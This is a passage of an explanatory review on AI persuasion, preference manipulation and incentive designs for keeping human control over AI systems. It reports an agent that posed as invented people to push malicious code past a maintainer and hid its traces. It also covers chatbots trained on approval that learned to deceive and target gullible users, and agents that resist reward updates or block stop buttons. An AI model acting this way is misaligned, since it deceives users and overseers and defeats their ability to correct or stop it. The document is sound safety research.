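Most of the effect on attitudes was temporary. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation. Earlier studies covered shorter periods. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author of two of them, as saying that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain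 and a third in the United States.

The design limits what the study can show, because the participants had volunteered for paid online surveys, the persuaders were strangers to them, and everything happened in text. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that this ability may be harder to turn into real-world influence. Linch (2026) takes a similar view in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, but also thinks that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

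The loss of effect over several months may be less reassuring for human control than for elections, because a person who approves a request or leaves a system running often decides soon after reading what the system wrote, when the effect is near its largest. But these experiments did not test decisions about whether to stop an AI system, and a trained overseer may be more suspicious than a survey participant. A shift of 13 points in average agreement also does not mean that 13% of people changed their decision. The slanted report in the household example had a much stronger effect than these experiments establish.

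Whether this counts as manipulation is also debatable. Simon uses that word only for influence that works by deceiving people, and describes persuasion as giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. But 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. To represent the difference, a world model would need variables for the number, pace and accuracy of the claims, and for how many the person could examine.

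### An attempt to get past a human reviewer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered an unplanned attack on a human approval step in July 2026. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

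In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. Maintainers of such projects review proposed changes and decide whether to accept them. The agent posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first security alert and has found no evidence of resulting harm.

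The agent had no instructions to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was trying to complete its assigned task, and a mistake in the setup sometimes led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from ordinary use. It is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

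A review step like this is a form of input-based control, since the code goes in only if the maintainer accepts it. This would still have been true if the pressure had succeeded. The agent tried to falsify the maintainer's evidence about who supported the change, so a world model would need a variable for who is really behind each message. The model could then represent several apparent supporters as a single agent.

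The maintainer's refusal should be weighed against the results of the persuasion experiments. The maintainer had the relevant expertise and could inspect the code directly, whereas survey participants had to judge claims about an unfamiliar policy. But one refusal is little evidence of how often reviewers would withstand this kind of pressure, and AISI considered the margin narrow in several of the cases because the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

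## Steering choices by changing preferences

A system that can change what people want has less need to select their information or arrange their options. Once their goals match what it already provides, their honest and well-informed choices will favour it. The household system did this when it made users anxious about handling money themselves, but that example assumed the change without explaining why a system would cause it. A real system may have an unintended incentive to change people's goals, because people are easier to satisfy when they want what it already provides.

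### Fanatics and yes-men

The forum post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes how this could happen with the apparently harmless instruction to satisfy human preferences. A designer might write the instruction as a sum over all the goals u that a person could have, in which each goal counts only if the person agrees to it:

R = sum over u of [the person agrees to u] × (score on u)

The bracket equals 1 if the person agrees and 0 if not. If her goals never change, the system pursues whatever she has agreed to, as the designer intended. If the system can change her goals, its best strategy is to get her to agree to the goal on which it can score highest. The post calls a person whose goals are changed in this way an engineered fanatic.

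Suppose the household system can score at most 5 on low bills and 8 on convenience. If a user cares about bills, the system can score at most 5 by leaving her preference as it is, but up to 8 if it can make her care about convenience instead.

The post discusses whether designers could detect this by changing the scale. If they double every score for low bills, a system that cannot affect people's goals behaves as before, since it still serves each person's actual goal as well as it can. A system that can affect them now has an incentive to make people care about bills, because 10 is more than 8. If people's final values depend on the arbitrary choice of scale, the system is probably choosing those values.

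However, the system might instead turn the person into a yes-man, who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man is useful to the system whatever the scale of the scores, so designers who doubled or halved them would get the same yes-man each time and see no sign of a problem. The system could also remain obedient throughout, whether it turned the person into a fanatic or a yes-man.

### A decision process in which the person changes

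Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of this situation. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. Their dynamic-reward version adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which the system's actions can change:

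T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). It reflects anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, because current methods for learning reward functions from people cannot cleanly separate these.

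A person in one cognitive state can evaluate events that happen while she is in another. Someone sober may have firm views about what her friends should let her do when drunk, but reject them once she is drunk. The model keeps both evaluations. A designer could instead treat θ as an ordinary part of the world's state and use a single reward function, but this would either implicitly assume that only the current self counts or leave open which self counts.

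If some policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, the designer can choose it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In each state, Bob scores the system's actions as follows.

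| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the system always to show it to him. No policy is best for both, so the designer has to decide which Bob's evaluation to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide. The scores below are ten-step totals, starting from natural Bob, for a system that never influences him and one that always does.

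| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | 100 | 1,000 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he starts | 100 | −1,000 |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | 100 | −1,000 |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how he changes | 100 | Forbidden |
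| Myopic | Bob at the current step, ignoring the future (first step shown) | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged | One self that the designer picks | 100 or −1,000 | −1,000 or 1,000 |
| ParetoUD | Every self, each of whom must do at least as well as with an inactive system | Allowed | Forbidden |

The real-time total for influence is 800 because natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores the other nine at 100 each. With only three steps, influence still scores higher, at 100 against 30 without it. Under final reward, it scores higher even with a single step, because influenced Bob judges every step.

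These two objectives resemble common training methods, at least under simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Many chatbot developers train on people's judgements of finished responses, which is closer to final reward because the response has already affected the judge.

Adding up the scores of Bob's different selves assumes that they share a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. If natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps his −100 should be replaced by a penalty large enough to outweigh all the later steps. But influenced Bob could then raise his own figure, and so on without end.

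### Why no objective works everywhere

Judging by the initial self gives the right answer for Bob, but that answer depends on where he starts. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward function, the system will work to keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers by chance.

This objective can also lead a system to make people lose the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him unhappy and averse to poetry. A system that serves his initial self urges him to become a poet and remain one, though his later self scores every further step at −10. The natural-shifts objective leads to the same policy, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system. Optimizing real-time reward, which did badly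 for Bob, leaves Derek alone, which Carroll and colleagues judge to be the acceptable outcome.

Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. In simple cases with two selves, where influence is possible once and cannot be reversed, real-time reward provably makes influence optimal for any sufficiently long horizon if the long-run average reward after influence exceeds the best average available without it. Any reward lost in converting someone is lost only once, while the gain continues. A short horizon may remove that incentive but can create others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets more reward now but leaves users disillusioned later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

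ParetoUD takes a more cautious approach. It admits a policy only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as θ would score it. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other passing policy improves on for some self without making another worse off. A system could still influence someone under this rule, provided that all her possible selves approve. Yet for Bob and for Derek the only policy that passes is to do nothing, and the constrained real-time objective gives the same result.

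That seems right for both men, but it is less clearly right for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana does not want nudges and scores one at −100. Energetic Diana scores it at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The states, actions, transitions and rewards are identical to Bob's, with different names. Any general objective that protects Bob therefore also forbids the trainer to nudge Diana. (Carroll and colleagues are not sure that the nudge is right, since it may be paternalistic. They mark it as hard to assess.)

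They conclude that the acceptable policy may be impossible to identify from the formal structure alone. A control predicate that refers only to these states, actions and rewards must likewise classify Bob's system and Diana's trainer the same way. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model omitting what makes the two cases different, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are mostly false. But they doubt that a designer could find and represent everything relevant in an open-ended setting. A social media system affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and the acceptable policy may differ for each.

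They find that each of the eight objectives either produces unwanted influence in some case or is so cautious that it often permits nothing. The examples are tiny, but they are enough to show that an objective can fail. The analysis assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. In practice designers would have to estimate both, which makes the problem harder. They define influence as a change from how the person would have developed if the system had been inactive, but inaction is difficult to specify for a system that people use all day.

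### Simulated recommenders

Early evidence on whether systems learn to shift preferences came from simulations. Two years before the dynamic-reward model, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes changed as they used a recommender. At each step a user saw a list of items and chose one, and the list affected what she would like next. The researchers represented a user's tastes and an item as lists of numbers, u and x, and took their dot product, uᵀx, as the item's value to the user.

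A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove the simulated users' tastes towards a single spot. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Under what the researchers called natural drift, the users' tastes stayed more spread out and tended to move in the opposite direction.

To score the recommenders, Carroll and colleagues compared how much users valued the items they chose with how much they would have valued the same items under natural drift:

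D = sum over t of E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜ(natural)]

For example, if a user now values an item at 0.9 and would otherwise have valued it at 0.3, that step adds 0.6. A large total means the recommender satisfies people mainly because it has changed their preferences. On their evaluation, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one. The myopic one did 40% worse than a third recommender, which they had penalised for causing such shifts.

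They also showed that a designer might anticipate the shifts before deployment. A neural network trained on records of past interactions predicted the simulated users' future tastes almost as well as a method given the true rules for how those tastes changed. However, the network had an important advantage because the researchers assumed they knew how tastes translate into choices.

These results show what an engagement-maximising system would do to users like the simulated ones, but not how much real recommenders change people, which Carroll and colleagues noted nobody had yet measured. Their comparison with natural drift is also debatable. They approximated natural drift with a recommender that picks items at random, which is still a recommender, and their score would penalise a system that introduced someone to music she came to love. Their later work on dynamic rewards includes natural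 drift as one of the eight objectives, and Derek's case is a counterexample to that objective.

### A chatbot trained on simulated users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a related test with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, which gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle. The conversations started from 128,000 different situations of four kinds.

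| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
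| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The model had already received safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these situations at the start. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

The advice setting is closest to Bob's case. The simulated users began undecided, for instance about whether to try smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model got higher ratings by changing what they did and how they then felt. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. The booking case mainly involves deception, since the user's goal of getting a ticket often stays the same.

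For therapy-style talk, they also dropped the assumption that every user rewards bad advice. They divided users into a "gameable" group, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and an independent group, who rated harmful advice poorly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A yes-man strategy is therefore possible without changing anyone much, if some people are already close to being yes-men and the system can find them. It would also be easy to miss, because a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would expect to see just one with a gameable user.

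The obvious remedies did not work reliably. When the researchers mixed in ordinary safety training, the harmful behaviour fell only a little, although the model did better on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped somewhat more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

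These results all come from one small model, now more than two years old, and from users the researchers designed to be exploitable. They show that this kind of training signal can produce targeted manipulation, but not how closely real users' approval resembles that signal. There is now some evidence on that question.

### Distortion in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. For example, if someone who wants to protect a forest asks Claude to write a public comment and submits it although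 it misstates her position, her action conflicts with her values even though she knows the facts and still cares about the forest.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to such a loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. For beliefs, the rating is mild if the AI fails to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion. The rating for value judgements is severe if the user systematically hands moral decisions to the AI, and the rating for actions is severe if she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life. In moderate and severe cases, Opus also checked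 for signs that the harm had occurred, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

The approximate rates below combine figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
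| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Distorted beliefs most often involved flattering agreement. Claude told some users that it had "CONFIRMED" their theories about being followed, and they built on each confirmation. When it distorted value judgements, it commonly judged people in the user's life, calling a partner toxic or telling the user to leave. When it distorted actions, it wrote complete messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Some of these users later wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

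The users had usually asked for what they got. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement, with Claude going along instead of redirecting them. This is quite different from the engineered fanatic, since nothing in the data suggests that Claude was moving people towards a goal of its own. But the researchers still had reason to think that some people were losing control of their own decisions, even though human inputs determined the output at every step.

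Accuracy is a concern because Claude models did the rating. Sharma and colleagues checked Opus against human raters and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since rating a moderate case as severe would count as agreement. Sharma and colleagues do not present the rates as precise estimates.

They also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average, on all three dimensions. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, but above average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs. A developer who trained directly on these ratings would therefore reward some of the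 behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced in simulation.

Instead of raw user ratings, developers can use a preference model, a program that scores responses during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering responses, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the model selected. On these artificial prompts, selecting more strongly for the model's preferred answers did not raise or lower the share of disempowering answers by much, whereas selecting for users' ratings might raise it.

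These findings do not establish that Claude changed anyone's beliefs or values. Each transcript is a single conversation with no comparison case, so a user who left convinced that she was being followed may have been equally convinced when she arrived. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations and was associated with higher rates of distortion. People in crisis may be more easily influenced, or they may bring more distorted beliefs and more desperate requests. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning people to assistants that behave differently, which Sharma and colleagues recommend.

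The trend over time is also hard to explain. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase was gradual and also appeared within the high-risk topics, so neither the new models nor a change in topics fully explains it. Different people may have begun to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

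The absence of confirmed cases of distorted value judgements is only weakly reassuring, because Sharma and colleagues could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed completely would have no regret to express, and researchers could not tell from a transcript whether her new values were still her own.

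## Removing the system's incentive to influence the human

A person's choices and stated values seldom show whether a system has shaped them, so some researchers have put the condition on the system's objective instead. If a system gains nothing when a person's request or wish changes, it has no incentive to slant its reports or make her dependent on it. This approach appeals to designers because it seems to avoid the question of which changes in a person are acceptable.

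### Compensating the system for being stopped

Suppose the household system earns 10 points from a user who lets it continue and none from a user who stops it. Half of users let it continue after reading the plain report, so it averages 5 points per user with that report. It averages 9.5 with the slanted one, so a system that maximises its points will slant the report.

Utility indifference removes this difference by paying the system a compensating reward whenever someone stops it. The idea goes back to a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong. Carey and Everitt analyse a version with two reward functions: R^N scores the system's normal task, and R^S scores how well it shuts down. The compensation is

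f = E[R^N | H=1] − E[R^S | H=0]

The system receives R^N if the user continues and R^S + f if she stops it, so its expected total is

P(H=1) × E[R^N | H=1] + P(H=0) × (E[R^S | H=0] + f) = E[R^N | H=1]

The probability of a stop request cancels out, so in the household example, where the compensation is 10 points, the system expects 10 points per user whichever report it sends.

However, E[R^N | H=1] is an average over the users who continue, and the system may be able to affect which users those are. Suppose the service would earn 10 points from half of the users and 2 from the rest. If users continue or stop regardless of which half they belong to, the average among those who continue is 6. If the system can get the second half to stop it, the average rises to 10, and the compensation rises too. The system therefore still has an incentive to influence requests, but now by getting some users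 to stop it.

Another problem is that the system may not prepare for a stop request. It chooses its first action to maximise its normal reward as if no request could come, so it has no reason to maintain a mechanism that it needs only for shutting down, or to avoid creating subagents that will not stop. Soares and colleagues pointed this out in 2015.

### Preparing for both requests

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with both problems by replacing the conditional expectations with interventions. The system chooses the policy that maximises

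E[R^N | do(H=1)] + E[R^S | do(H=0)]

This approach evaluates each policy in two imagined worlds, one where somebody has set the request to "continue" and one where somebody has set it to "stop". Because these interventions cut the request off from its causes, a report that changes how often users continue does not change the score. The same feature of interventions that made the obedience test insensitive to manipulation is useful here because it removes the system's reward for manipulating.

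The second term gives the system a reason to prepare for shutdown. Let R^S be −k if the system is still running and 0 if it has stopped. A policy that sets up a second program to carry on after shutdown then loses k points in the "stop" world, even if no real user ever asks the system to stop.

Neither method gives the system a reason to inform anyone. If sending a plain report takes effort that lowers the score by 0.1 points, the household system scores 9.9 with the report and 10 without it. It will therefore send nothing, and outcomes will match users' wishes 60% of the time instead of 90%. If the slanted report links to a page with an advertisement that earns 0.1 points, sending that report scores 10.1, so the system will send it and 95% of users will continue.

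Both methods also fail in the example by Carey and Everitt in which manipulation may lead a human not to request shutdown when she should. Both select the policy of manipulating her and then obeying her. Causal indifference ignores any effect on the request, so manipulating her must benefit the system in some other way.

### Delicate variables

A designer might want a system to leave other things alone besides the request. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the method to any variable they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. Even a designer who could describe the "right" beliefs might think it unethical to reward a system for producing them.

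A path-specific objective takes three steps:

1. The designer draws a causal graph and marks the delicate variable, Z.
2. The designer chooses a default action or baseline policy and works out what value Z would take under it.
3. The system scores each possible action by the reward it would bring if Z had that default value and everything else responded to the action as usual.

If a is the action, ā the default action and U the total reward, the score is U(a, Z_ā). No path from the action to the reward now runs through Z, and Farquhar and colleagues show that a system optimal for this objective has no incentive to control Z. Causal indifference is the special case in which Z is the human's request.

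The first example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate and fixes it at "on the path", the short path appears blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long path.

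The objective does not require the agent to keep the person dry. When the researchers made the agent take a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately used the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this kind of adaptation is often desirable, since the agent responds to the world as it is. It is harder to accept when the delicate variable is what someone wants, because a system that accidentally made a user dependent would be free to take advantage of her dependence from then on.

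The researchers also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who received good recommendations visited more often. The researchers marked users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, because building loyalty through good service seemed legitimate. Compared with ordinary training, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

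Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand competing attempts to change them. But they regard proving stability as an open problem, and stability did not hold in their simulation.

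### Learning what people want without steering the answer

So far, the designer has supplied the reward function, but many systems learn it from people while acting, which gives them another opportunity to influence those people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so the child will score 10 by aiming to be a banker and 1 by aiming to be a doctor. Whether the child can take advantage of this difference depends on what the parents would say.

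| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Nothing, since either parent reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, with banker and doctor equally likely | Sometimes changes the answer, but leaves the odds the same | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

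Learning is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. With h for the history of actions and observations, μ for a possible environment and R for a reward function, the condition is

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The first factor on the right does not involve the agent's actions. The second represents ordinary learning about which environment the agent is in. The condition fails when the parents' answers are independent, because in some environments the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, so no fact about the environment determines which goal is correct.

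Unriggable learning meets a weaker condition, under which the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. On average, then, the agent cannot push the result towards an easier goal. But Armstrong and colleagues show that it may still manipulate the process. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to earn a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

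Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse on every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother. Asking the father would then be better whichever career is right. The child still asks the mother, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

The researchers trained simple agents on a small grid to see these effects. Collecting money scored 10 for a banker, collecting a stethoscope scored 1 for a doctor, and each step reduced the score by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared a standard agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

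| What the parents would say | What the standard agent did | Its true score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Went to hear the answer it already expected, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the agent could predict the answer but avoided hearing it. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right and valued the money more than the stethoscope.

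The other agent illustrates a general remedy: any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the goal depends on what people would have said under some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to following an instruction in an envelope. The agent can interfere if somebody will write the instruction in an hour, but interference achieves nothing if the agent must follow the instruction that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on.

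This remedy can weaken human control. If the default is that the household system sends no report, its goal will be whatever each user would have chosen without one, which matches her wish 60% of the time. If the system then sends her the plain report and she changes her mind for good reasons, her new choice will not affect the goal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent rigging, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, but human control is largely meant to let people correct the designers' mistakes.

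### Pressure on the people at the terminal

A more practical design lets people keep correcting the system but tries to make it neutral about their corrections. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives an agent an input terminal through which authorised people can upload a new reward function. On its own, the terminal would give the agent an incentive to manipulate these people, because some reward functions are much easier to satisfy than others. Holtman therefore adds a balancing term whenever the reward function changes:

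value expected under the old function − value expected under the new one

Like the compensation in utility indifference, this cancels whatever the agent would gain or lose from the update.

Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory. At first a petrol car is worth 2 points and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, people come to prefer electric cars and upload a function that values a petrol car at −2. In each step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the update. Building one fewer petrol car loses the agent 2 points, but each step of delay gains it 10, the difference between ten petrol cars before the update and ten electric cars after it. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbied, and with enough lobbying power it prevented the update altogether. It never lobbied when the term was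 included, at any level of power he tried.

Holtman proves that the agent with the balancing term always takes the action it would take if its current reward function were never going to change. Under certain conditions, the agent is also indifferent to who or what controls the terminal in future. This indifference protects the operators from the agent, but it gives the agent no reason to protect the terminal from an intruder. Holtman lists bribery, blackmail and attacks on the agent among the remaining concerns.

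*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) rebuilds the same agent in a form that is easier to inspect. The agent plans in a planning world, a model that resembles the real world except that the current reward function stays in force whatever the terminal later receives. It then takes the action that is best in the planning world in the real one. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's future signal because that signal cannot affect its reward in the planning world.

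The terminal itself is still on such a path. If the agent makes paperclips, it could melt the terminal down for metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier source of metal nearby.

The people who operate these controls are harder to deal with, because they can also be useful to the agent. Holtman describes an agent with a stop button that has no effect in the planning world. The agent has no direct reason to stop anyone pressing it, but it might make more paperclips by threatening people into helping. If the model represents people accurately, it will predict that threats work better once the agent has blocked access to the button. The agent would then restrict human control to obtain human labour. Holtman advises overseers to watch for this and reach the button first, so the safety of the design again depends on people noticing in time.

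Planning with a false model can have stranger effects. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, the people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal does not work. Real people have a working terminal, so they lack this reason to attack, but the agent would still act on a plan that expects an attack.

*Corrigibility Transformation* takes a different approach to updates. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lets the agent accept or reject each update and gives it the reward

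value of the action under the original goal if the agent rejects the update + δ if it accepts

where δ is a small positive bonus. The agent looks only one step ahead, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the sake of later rewards. Long-term planning remains possible because the first term already contains the action's long-run value. The bonus makes acceptance strictly better than rejection, whereas indifference leaves the agent neutral. However, the reward is for accepting the update that arrives, whether or not the people who sent it were well informed.

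### Drawing the right graph

All these methods remove only the incentives that act through the variables the designer has marked. Suppose the household system uses causal indifference, and it earns 12 points instead of 10 from each user who feels unable to manage money themselves, because those users buy extra services. Setting every request to "continue" removes the system's incentive to influence the request, but the system still scores higher if it makes the users dependent.

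The designer could mark the user's wishes as delicate too. But the system might also benefit from influencing her mood, her habits or her friends' opinions, and each of these would need to be marked. If the designer marked everything about her as delicate, the system would have no incentive to satisfy her with good service. The recommender experiment avoided this by leaving loyalty unmarked, which was a judgement about what kind of influence is legitimate. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

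It may also be unclear which variables there are to mark. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that such graphs assume clean boundaries between a person's beliefs, her preferences and the AI system, and that a system's internal representation of the world may not contain these boundaries.

Even with the right graph, the scores are hard to calculate. A path-specific objective requires the reward that would follow if the system took one action while the person developed as though the system had taken another. Nobody can observe this combination, and Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone cannot determine the effect over more than one time step. A simulator can calculate the effect, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the simulator represents people.

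### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the value that the designer substitutes for the delicate variable, and it affects what the system prepares for. Causal indifference gives the two requests equal weight, but a designer might prefer to weight them by how often people make them:

p × E[R^N | do(H=1)] + (1 − p) × E[R^S | do(H=0)]

Suppose the household system loses 1 point for maintaining its shutdown mechanism and 10 points for failing to stop on request. If p is 0.5, the expected loss from maintenance is 0.5 points and the expected loss it prevents is 5, so the system maintains the mechanism. If p is 0.95, the expected loss from maintenance is 0.95 and the expected loss it prevents is only 0.5, so the system lets the mechanism decay. Utility indifference corresponds to p=1, which is why it gives the system no reason to prepare at all. A designer who estimated p from users who had received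 the slanted report would get 0.95. Raising the penalty for failing to stop above 19 points would restore the incentive in this case, but a designer who trusted the estimate might see no need to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues discuss three ways to set a baseline for a person's state. The designer can simulate how the person would develop under a trusted policy, use a rule for how people tend to change, or keep the person's state fixed. They consider the first the most principled, though it needs a good simulation and a trusted policy. In their recommender experiment, the baseline policy picked topics at random, which also changed people's tastes. The third option is simple, but people change without any manipulation, and often for the better. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a news recommender that keeps its users informed.

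No choice of baseline gives the system a reason to inform people, because its score uses the baseline value of the delicate variable whatever report it sends. If the designer takes well-informed users as the baseline, the system will plan as though its users were well informed, but it will still have no reason to inform them.

### Influence without an incentive

Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive to influence people is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may fail to learn a manipulative strategy that would increase its reward, perhaps because it has had too little training. A language model may also pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating human text that contains it, without any reward for influencing people. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn, so removing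 an incentive could prevent a good deal of harm, though it would not guarantee that a system never manipulates people.

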